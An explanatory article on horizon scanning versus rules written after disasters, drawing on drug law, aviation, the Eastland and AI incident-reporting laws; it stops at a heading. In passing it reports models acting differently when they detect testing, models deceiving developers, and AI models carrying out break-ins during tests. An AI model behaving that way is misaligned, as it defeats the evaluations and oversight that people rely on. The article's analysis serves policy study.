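# Government horizon scanning for new technological threats, compared with regulation that follows precedent

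## What are horizon scanning and precedent-driven regulation?

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of threats and opportunities that policy does not yet cover. In precedent-driven regulation, regulators wait until harm has happened, or until they have measured evidence of it, and then fit the rules to that harm. Governments use both to deal with the dangers of new technology. The choice between them is hardest when a technology changes quickly and its worst possible effects have never occurred. Artificial intelligence (AI) is in that position now, as genetic engineering was in the 1970s.

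Britain's official definition of horizon scanning is a systematic examination of information to find threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities "beyond the Parliamentary term". The definition comes from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day, and the Government Office for Science still uses it in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025). Scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a development that may later matter, such as a first scientific paper on a new technique. They aim to notice what might happen while there is still time to prepare, a more modest task than predicting what will happen.

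In the years after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, horizon scanners at the Government Office for Science kept seeing signs that AI was opening new possibilities in robotics. They consulted more than 40 experts in government, industry and universities to judge how much of this was hype. They reported in techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025) that AI could make robots far more adaptable, that the necessary data and models still needed work, and that Britain would benefit only if its industry adopted the machines. The scan was prompted by these early signs rather than by an accident, and it resulted in advice to departments.

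Cryptocurrency went the other way. Before 2017, as Ahern (2025) recounts in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, governments around the world thought the underlying ledger technology too immature to regulate in financial markets. Regulators stirred only when companies began a boom in selling newly created digital tokens to the public. Then the trading platform FTX collapsed in late 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. For many regulators, Ahern writes, that ended the case for leaving the industry outside the rules. They now had a specific failure to write rules against. (The European Union's crypto law of 2023 grew out of a strategy from 2020, so even here the match between one disaster and one law is loose.)

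Most working regimes fall somewhere between the two approaches. In civil aviation, engineers build several layers of protection into aircraft, procedures and training to guard against crashes that have not happened. The industry also tracks minor failures closely and shares the lessons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, classes nuclear power with aviation as a system with precaution built into its equipment and routines.

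Tests of AI models fall in the middle too. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It provides measured evidence of an ability before anyone has used that ability to do harm. A government or company can promise in advance to respond to a given result in a particular way, and that result is then a trigger. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of which contain such promises.

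### From a first sign to a rule

A warning has to pass through several people or organisations before it changes anything. Countries divide this work differently, but the usual arrangement is roughly as follows.

| Step | The work | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Collect weak signals and sort them | Foresight units, departmental scanning teams, intelligence agencies, outside researchers |
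| Assess | Judge how likely the harm is, how bad and how soon | Technical institutes, risk analysts, intelligence assessors |
| Advise | Put the judgement, with options, before people who can act on it | Chief scientific advisers, expert panels |
| Decide | Choose to act, watch or wait, and find the money and legal authority | Ministers, cabinets, legislatures |
| Act | Write, apply and enforce the measure | Regulators, departments, courts |

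The Government Office for Science covers the first three steps in Britain. Its staff gather signals, write rapid technology assessments and advise the prime minister and cabinet, but they cannot decide which issues to act on. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, also separate this choice from scanning. They say it typically happens after the scan, and there is always a chance that nobody follows up the findings. They think that chance may be higher when researchers produce a scan that no policymaker asked for.

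If any step fails, the whole process fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The whole process then succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Perfecting detection alone would raise that to only about 41%. The last step is easy to neglect, but when Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy in 2024, the specialists largely agreed that the durability of AI law would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail.

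Precedent-driven regulation follows the same chain but starts with news of an accident instead of a scan, and public alarm shortens the argument over whether to act. The McGuinness Institute's *Anticipatory Governance* (2026), a draft diagram, compares the two routes. In the first, a weak signal leads to exploration, an agreed strategy and then action, with reviews along the way. In the second, information arrives late and, if the usual measures fail, media headlines lead to a policy scramble.

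A visible disaster does not guarantee a good rule either. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, to count the machines on the internet. He lost control of it, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that researchers had seen the weaknesses long before; a 1976 article had already described how hard it was to secure most operating systems. Morris became the first person convicted under a 1986 computer crime law, but neither the early detection nor the worm led to a decision to fix the weaknesses. The chance to secure the internet's foundations passed as it grew into a commercial network with many more owners and users.

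### Hazard, risk and three kinds of novelty

Officials and experts use several words for danger, with different meanings. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Coal-fired power is a hazard with a well-measured risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed about 23,600 Americans in 2004 and, after tighter controls, 13,200 in 2010.

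Under uncertainty, people can describe the possible outcomes but have no reliable odds for them. A meltdown at a new design of reactor is an example, because the system is complicated and serious failures are too rare to provide a reliable failure rate. Deep uncertainty is worse, because experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. When laboratories on Long Island and near Geneva were building powerful particle colliders, a few experts thought the chance of a collision destroying the Earth was high enough to require a serious assessment, while others called the idea implausible or impossible. Comparison with better-known processes gave only very weak upper limits on the probability. A risk register, a government's list of possible emergencies rated for likelihood and impact, requires numbers that nobody has in such a case.

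How much help the past gives also depends on what exactly is new.

Some new technologies cause a known harm by a new means. Bengio and colleagues document that criminals now use AI to produce material for scams and blackmail, but laws against fraud already exist. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over four decades involved harms of this kind, because new machines still emit familiar pollutants that behave in familiar ways. Regulators can still act late, as when carmakers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone made them cut emissions.

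*A foreseen harm that has never happened* is an unprecedented threat that people can at least describe. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that organisms carrying recombined DNA might escape and spread catastrophically. Research stopped while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. A current example is the threat that an amateur could build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues report, the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often such an event would occur, but people can test for the danger because they can picture it.

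Horizon scanning cannot list a harm that nobody has imagined. Chlorofluorocarbons were widely used, and people thought them harmless, when the chemists Molina and Rowland worked out in the 1970s that chlorine from them destroys the ozone layer. In such cases, a scanner can at most shorten the time between discovery and response. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats a newly found mechanism of harm as a better predictor of delay and conflict than a new technology, because scientists need time to settle the claim and the threatened industries have strong reasons to dispute it.

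### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known account of why regulation is so difficult to time. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but regulators do not know what to forbid because the product is still changing and many of its effects depend on what people do with it at scale. Once the effects are plain, the technology is hard to steer because companies, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around it and will defend it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

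A related argument concerns natural resources such as fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can take each year without ruining the stock, and people who profit from fishing press for the optimistic estimate. Their influence is part of the reason knowledge is weak, which Collingridge's sequence of early and late stages doesn't account for.

The record since 1980 shows that technology can be controlled, contrary to what the dilemma implies if taken literally. Regulators know enough early on when the mechanism of harm is familiar, and they keep control late when a small number of competent organisations run standardised equipment, as in nuclear power. The dilemma is most severe for tools with many possible uses whose effects depend on how people behave. AI raises a further difficulty because the term covers so many different activities that a single rule can easily apply to the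 wrong ones. Genus and Stirling list Collingridge's remedies, including keeping several technical options open and preferring systems that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be mistaken. For example, it is easier to change course with many small power stations than with a few enormous ones.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others under none. This can happen even when everyone understands the danger and no lobby opposes new rules.

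The mismatch is large in AI because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Bengio and colleagues give an example of a rule becoming outdated. Some governments set duties according to how much computing power a developer uses to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. European lawmakers have tried to prevent this problem by regulating uses and effects rather than naming particular techniques.

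Some of the lag is deliberate. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged*, the American Academy of Actuaries gives two reasons for regulators to wait. An innovation may fizzle out, which would waste the work of writing rules for it, and rules written too soon may be far too strict or too lax.

### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls these difficulties the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts contributed to it, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, AI capabilities change rapidly, but evidence about new risks and what reduces them emerges slowly. Governments that act on limited evidence may entrench ineffective or even harmful policies, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The first edition, published in 2025, gave a milder warning about acting early, saying that the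 measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary".

Acting early risks a false alarm, where the threat turns out to be absent or minor, while waiting risks a missed threat, where nobody acts on a real danger in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage of evidence to gaps in the science and to developers knowing things about their own systems that governments do not. Testing supplies only part of the missing evidence, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested.

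The dilemma also creates tension within government, because civil services have spent years learning to base policy on evidence. Horizon scanners bring them issues for which, as Wintle and colleagues acknowledge, a definitive body of evidence may not exist. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence is not limited to observed harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. People disagree about how far that reasoning justifies early action on AI.

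### From war planning to AI

Organised foresight began with military planning. Before the First World War, the secretariat of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence worked on a "War Book" of contingency plans. According to a text from Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, this work sped up only after a scare in 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco. During the Second World War, the American military studied technological, demographic and political trends that could affect the fighting. In the Cold War, foresight narrowed to national survival under the threat of nuclear attack. *Foresight in governments*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, describes the role of the RAND Corporation, a think tank the American government created in the 1940s, as ground-breaking.

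Civilian units came later, often growing out of defence ministries. Singapore's first experiment took place in its Ministry of Defence in the late 1980s, according to *Who We Are* by the Centre for Strategic Futures. The government set up a scenario office under the prime minister in 1995, added a Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004, and founded the centre in 2009. In Britain, Day's 2013 review recommended how scanning should work across government, and individual departments now run their own scans. Defra, the environment department, for example, describes its search for weak signals in *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025).

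Governments turned their attention to AI risks in 2023, again after a shock. The Government Office for Science describes the release of ChatGPT as a "technology surprise" that spurred international action on these risks. In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and commissioned a shared assessment of the evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Further summits followed in Seoul and Paris, and the report's second edition appeared in February 2026, in time for the next summit in India.

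## Why do rules so often follow disasters, and how well does that work?

In most of the well-known cases, specialists had described the danger before the disaster, and often someone had already drafted a remedy, but legislators were busy with other matters. Political scientists who study how governments set priorities can explain fairly well how disasters change those priorities.

### From a disaster to a law

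A legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time. It leaves the rest to small circles of officials, specialists and companies, who are mostly content with the existing rules. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call such a circle's control over its subject a policy monopoly. In their theory, policy barely changes for years, then changes rapidly when outsiders begin to pay attention. Drawing on their work, Birkland (2019) explains in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that new attention to a public problem is usually negative, which weakens defenders of the status quo.

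Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* studies focusing events, which are sudden shocks that draw attention to a problem. It compares the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, strikes a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Insiders therefore can't explain it away before the public learns of it. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event has focused attention until its effects appear, and he looks for those effects over the following two years.

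Passing a law takes more than attention to a problem. John Kingdon interviewed people working on American health and transport policy, and described problems, policy ideas and political moods as three separate streams. Experts and campaigners draft solutions all the time, whether or not anyone needs them. A policy window opens when a pressing problem, a finished proposal and a receptive mood coincide, and it soon closes.

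The usual sequence begins when reporters cover the disaster. Advocates then present it as a policy failure that their existing proposal would have prevented. Legislators need to be seen acting, and they take up the proposal because it is ready. Opponents try to delay action until the alarm fades and the debate turns to costs.

A disaster's effect on policy is far from certain. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 revived arguments about nuclear power in Japan, Europe and the United States, and countries drew different conclusions from it. Birkland once assumed that disasters taught people about the underlying problem. He now argues that a large event becomes a symbol, which each side interprets to suit its own goals.

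Kingdon also thought a policy window could open without a disaster, when an indicator such as the crime rate changes. A worrying test result for an AI model might have the same effect. But he found that people in government often don't take notice of an indicator until there is a crisis.

### American drug law, 1937 to 1962

The United States rewrote its drug law after two disasters a generation apart, and the first rewrite limited the damage from the second.

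By the 1930s many people agreed that the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was obsolete. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put together an exhibit of harmful but legal products, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". Even so, the bill to replace the Act stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's own history.

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 15 US states in 1937, many of them children with sore throats. In June of that year, a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee drug company, reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance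 and fragrance but not for toxicity, because no law required that, and began shipping it in September.

The FDA sent almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists after the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Their only legal ground was that the label said "elixir", which implied that the medicine contained alcohol, when it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

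President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Because of the elixir, the act included a new section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol, which the elixir contained, could destroy the kidneys. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for some years and was still doing so. Those cases had not led Congress to act, probably because they did not happen as a single event.

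Thalidomide was a much larger disaster. Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, sold it over the counter from 1957 as a treatment for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in 1961, the drug had injured about 5,000 West German children, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. At least 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations.

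The American application for thalidomide went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) relates that it was only the second application she had reviewed, and that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy. Approval was automatic unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Kelsey kept judging the safety data incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, despite growing pressure from the company. Clarke notes in *50 Years Ago* that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug. In 1961 reports began to link it to birth defects.

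The 1938 Act left a large gap because it did not control drug trials. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that about 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in an unregulated trial. The usual count of affected American children is 17.

Congress could easily have passed a narrower law in 1938 that only banned diethylene glycol in medicines. That would have dealt with the elixir but done nothing about thalidomide. Because the Act required evidence of safety in general, Kelsey could hold back thalidomide before anyone at the FDA knew what was wrong with it. She deserves part of the credit, though, since a less stubborn reviewer could have let the 60-day review period run out.

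Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for tighter drug laws for two years, but few in Congress had listened. The Washington Post reported Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962, and the Kefauver–Harris Amendments became law on 10 October. They ended automatic approval and required companies to report harmful effects. They also required proof that a drug works, although the thalidomide disaster was a failure of safety. Kefauver already had a bill ready when the chance to pass it came, much as Kingdon's account would predict.

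### Learning from accidents that an industry survives

Writing rules after an accident has some advantages. Investigators can usually establish the cause, so regulators know what the rule must prevent, and they can compare deaths before and after to see whether it works. People who have seen the damage also accept burdens they would otherwise resist. According to the FDA's history, public outcry over the elixir pushed the 1938 bill through Congress.

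Aviation has used these advantages well. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountainside, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the government opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots can report mistakes in confidence and with some protection from penalties. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go straight to the regulator.

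Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that air passengers' risk of death worldwide fell from about one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a drop of about 97%. Better engines, instruments and training account for some of the drop, and nobody can say exactly how much came from rules written after crashes.

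Learning from disasters depends on having many chances to observe failures. Airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year, so a fault that destroys one flight in ten million appears about four times a year. Each time, investigators get wreckage and recordings to study, and even after the worst crash the industry can still apply what they find. Few other technologies provide lessons so often with such limited harm.

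### Late laws and hasty ones

If governments wait for harm before they regulate, somebody is harmed first, and the wait can be long even when a remedy is already before a committee. After a big enough shock, the problem is haste. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later relied on one section of it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

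Lawmakers also tend to legislate against the disaster they have just seen. The standard example comes from shipping, and it is partly wrong.

### Did the Titanic's lifeboat rules capsize the Eastland?

The Titanic sank in April 1912 with too few lifeboats, and regulators concluded that passenger ships needed more of them. On 24 July 1915, the excursion steamer Eastland rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. It was carrying 11 lifeboats and 37 rafts, most of them on its upper decks. Lochbaum writes in *What is the “Eastland Phenomena”?* that the owners added the boats to comply with the new safety laws, and that without the Titanic disaster the Eastland "very likely would not have capsized".

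The Seamen's Act, which required more lifeboats, became law in March 1915 but was not due to take effect until November, months after the Eastland's owners added three boats and six rafts in July. *Remembering the Eastland* (Christensen, 2015) explains why they acted early. In April 1912 federal inspectors had begun to set lifeboat space by the number of passengers instead of the ship's tonnage, which cut the Eastland's limit to 2,000 passengers for the 1913 season. The owners added the boats and rafts to raise the limit to 2,500 before the new Act could lower it. They did so partly because of the response to the Titanic and partly because they wanted to carry more people.

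The boats and rafts were also only part of the weight added that year. Those added in July weighed an estimated 10 to 14 tons, while the concrete that the owners had laid over rotting decks that spring weighed between 30 and nearly 60 tons. The concrete sat lower than the boats, so each ton did less harm. Five hundred more passengers, at an assumed 140 pounds each, would have weighed another 35 tons. Two of the ship's other lifeboats dated from 1905, seven years before the Titanic sank.

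The Eastland had been unsteady from the start. In July 1904 it nearly capsized with about 3,000 people aboard. A ship's resistance to tipping depends on its metacentric height, the distance between its centre of gravity and the point around which it effectively pivots when it leans. Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania* cites the historian George Hilton, who wrote that a metacentric height of two to four feet would have been normal for such a ship. By the day of the disaster, alterations had reduced the Eastland's to four inches.

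Hilton blamed a poor design that the post-Titanic equipment had made top-heavy, while the courts blamed the chief engineer. In *The Eastland* (1935), the Seventh Circuit upheld findings that the ship was seaworthy and that the engineer had mishandled the water in its ballast tanks. But the case was about whether the owner could limit its liability, and the court had to accept the findings if substantial evidence supported them. The engineer had died during the litigation, and Hilton thought he was a convenient man to blame. Closer to the time, The Marine Review, a trade journal, also thought the crew had mishandled the ballast, but it did not excuse the owners for running a ship known for poor stability.

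The lifeboats probably contributed by adding the last few tons to a ship that was already close to tipping, but it is too strong to claim that they caused the disaster. Rule-making still failed. In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, an executive at another shipping company, told a Senate committee that the additional boats would probably make a Great Lakes ship capsize. Congress required the boats anyway, and the inspection service had no power to order a stability test. Within two weeks of the disaster, Chicago made such tests compulsory for big lake steamers.

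After a ship disaster, Chicago could at least test the next ship. But if the first occurrence of an unprecedented threat is catastrophic, there may be nothing left to fix, or nobody to fix it. *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), an advocacy piece from the Center for AI Policy, argues for acting on foresight, as Bommasani and colleagues do. It cites Mount St. Helens, which geologists were reasonably confident would erupt in 1980 after more than a century of quiet. The comparison makes AI threats look easier to predict than they are, because geologists had other volcanoes to learn from. The piece also argues, more practically, that officials who lack the evidence to write good safety rules can start by requiring companies to report what goes wrong.

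### What AI developers must report

People outside AI companies have been collecting reports of AI failures for several years. The AI Incident Database, which took aviation as its model, opened in 2020, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor. Both rely mainly on press reports, so they miss most of the failures that companies notice privately. The newer laws are meant to reveal some of these, starting with failures of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

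| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with it; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
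| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible fixes | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in effect |

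The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, complicates the last date. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and left the August 2026 transparency duties unchanged. The postponement covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements. Article 73 is in a later part, so on a plain reading its date did not move. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it applies to almost no one until the definition takes effect. A regulator or court could interpret this differently.

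The Omnibus also fits the older pattern of rules following harm. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendment delayed some compliance duties while adding restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material. Lawmakers thus acted on harm that already had victims while postponing duties aimed mostly at future harm. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

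Compared with aviation, the laws set a high bar for what counts as an incident. The United crew's near miss in 1974 hurt nobody, but a report of it might have saved 92 people. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it probably would not cover the break-ins that AI models carried out during tests in 2026, which their developers disclosed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

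### Would an AI crisis make countries cooperate?

A national legislature can pass a law in the months after a disaster, but an international agreement needs rival countries to act together. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) argues that the obstacle is national interest rather than a lack of foresight. The United States and China each put national advantage first, and smaller powers want access to the technology more than limits on it. The paper concludes that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

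A crisis would open a window but guarantee nothing. The paper identifies four conditions that affect what comes out of it:

- Leaders have to present the event as a shared danger and not an isolated fault.
- Somebody whose authority others accept has to be able to act quickly.
- Legal powers, forums or emergency procedures have to exist already, because crises speed up their use but rarely create them.
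- Enough of the powerful parties have to gain from keeping the reform once the alarm has passed.

The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions fairly well. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and staff to intervene. Governments turned an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, into the stronger Financial Stability Board, and agreed new capital rules for banks. Regulators now score the largest banks and automatically apply closer supervision to those that score above a set threshold. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, governments likewise had a place to negotiate, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

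Much less of this is in place for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues note that most regulators lack the computing power to test frontier models themselves and depend on what developers choose to tell them. They recommend drafting treaties now for use in a crisis, and giving national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers with triggers agreed in advance. They also want governments to invest in ways to shut models down and to keep private channels of communication open between rival states.

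The paper looks closely at only three crises: the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. All three were famous and drew large responses, so they cannot show how often a crisis leads to no response. The paper describes the global response to COVID-19 as disjointed, even though the pandemic was by far the deadliest of the three, which suggests that the scale of the harm does not alone determine how well governments respond. An AI crisis might also be harder to interpret than a bank failure, since governments already disagree about what AI systems can do.

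Krasodomski (2026) returned to the subject in December, in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, as Britain prepared to chair the G20, the group of large economies that led the response to the 2008 financial crisis. He thinks Britain can use the position to press for global guardrails, but only if the United States and China join.

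## How do governments search for new threats and rank them?

Governments that want to prepare for crises in advance have to choose which of many possible ones to prepare for. They ask experts to nominate and score new issues. They also write scenarios of how the future might turn out, and keep registers that rate the likelihood and impact of possible emergencies. These methods can fail even when officials have the right danger on the list, as Britain found in 2020.

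### One scan, step by step

A scan begins with far more candidates than anyone can investigate. Many other scans have copied the yearly scan of threats to wildlife led by the Cambridge conservation scientist William Sutherland. In that scan, each participant asks colleagues for ideas and submits a few, with a short note on the evidence. Organisers can add issues from journals, patents and news reports.

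Software helps with the reading by grouping thousands of papers by subject and flagging phrases that authors have suddenly begun to use. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a programme called FUSE to find emerging technologies in this way. But a phrase becomes common only after many people have started writing about the subject. A weak signal in a single paper looks much like a mistake or a dead end until a specialist reads it.

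The organisers merge duplicates and drop well-known issues. Participants then score the rest in private, usually on how new each issue is and how much it could matter. Scoring in private makes it harder for a famous professor or a senior official to sway the others.

Two procedures are commonly used to combine experts' judgments. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give scores and reasons, read an anonymous summary of what the others wrote, and score again, all without having to meet. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Australian researchers developed later, adds open discussion. To estimate a probability, each expert privately gives the lowest plausible figure, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. The experts then compare answers, discuss the differences with a facilitator and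 make a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree.

Here is an invented example, in which four experts score five issues out of ten and the government can afford to investigate two.

| Issue | First scores | Average | Scores after discussion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with cloned voices | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 8.0 | 5, 6, 4, 5 | 5.0 |
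| Drones near airports | 7, 7, 6, 8 | 7.0 | 6, 6, 5, 7 | 6.0 |
| Desktop machines that print DNA | 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7.0 |
| Loss of satellite time signals | 3, 9, 2, 4 | 4.5 | 7, 9, 6, 8 | 7.5 |
| Hacked household robots | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 4.0 | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 4.0 |

Based on the first scores, the government would investigate voice fraud and drones. During the discussion, the expert who gave satellite signals a 9 explains that phone networks, power grids and banks use them to keep time. The other three had considered only drivers getting lost. Another participant points out that banks and airports already have staff working on voice fraud and drones, so a scan for neglected dangers adds little there. The first expert adds that companies selling DNA by post can check their orders, but a laboratory with its own DNA printer doesn't need to order from them. The government ends up investigating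 satellite signals and DNA printers instead.

The issue's first scores averaged 4.5, which suggested mild interest but hid a disagreement between one participant who gave it a 9 and three who scored it low. An organiser who cut the bottom two issues before the discussion would have removed the eventual winner, so some scans let participants rescue an issue they think the others have misunderstood. Discussion can correct a misreading but can't show that a danger is real, so the satellite expert might have been persuasive and still wrong.

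### What 272 experts thought about AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The study used 24 categories of risk, which an earlier project had derived from 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks.

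Experts rated only the categories they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, then assuming that both make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights.

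These five risks had the highest average severity if nothing changes:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | The same chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
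| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. They gave all 24 at least a 5% chance even with practical efforts to reduce them.

The order of the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average, so they make the experts look closer together than they were. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues report that they disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, than about those with one, such as cybercrime.

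The percentages are also hard to interpret because an event counts as catastrophic if it causes either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $10 million or more, which would make a million deaths equivalent to at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who gave false information a 13% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of a very expensive fraud wave, not mass death. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

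The panel may also have overestimated the risks, because some experts nominated themselves and all of them rated the subjects they work on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01–0.35%, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths or more, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

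When respondents picked their three biggest worries from all 24, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the worries but twentieth by severity. A government's priority list would therefore depend on which question it asked.

The experts agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. They thought users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose models had the most responsibility. The study did not cover which remedies would work, so it ranks dangers without showing where money would do the most good.

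### Five possible worlds in 2030

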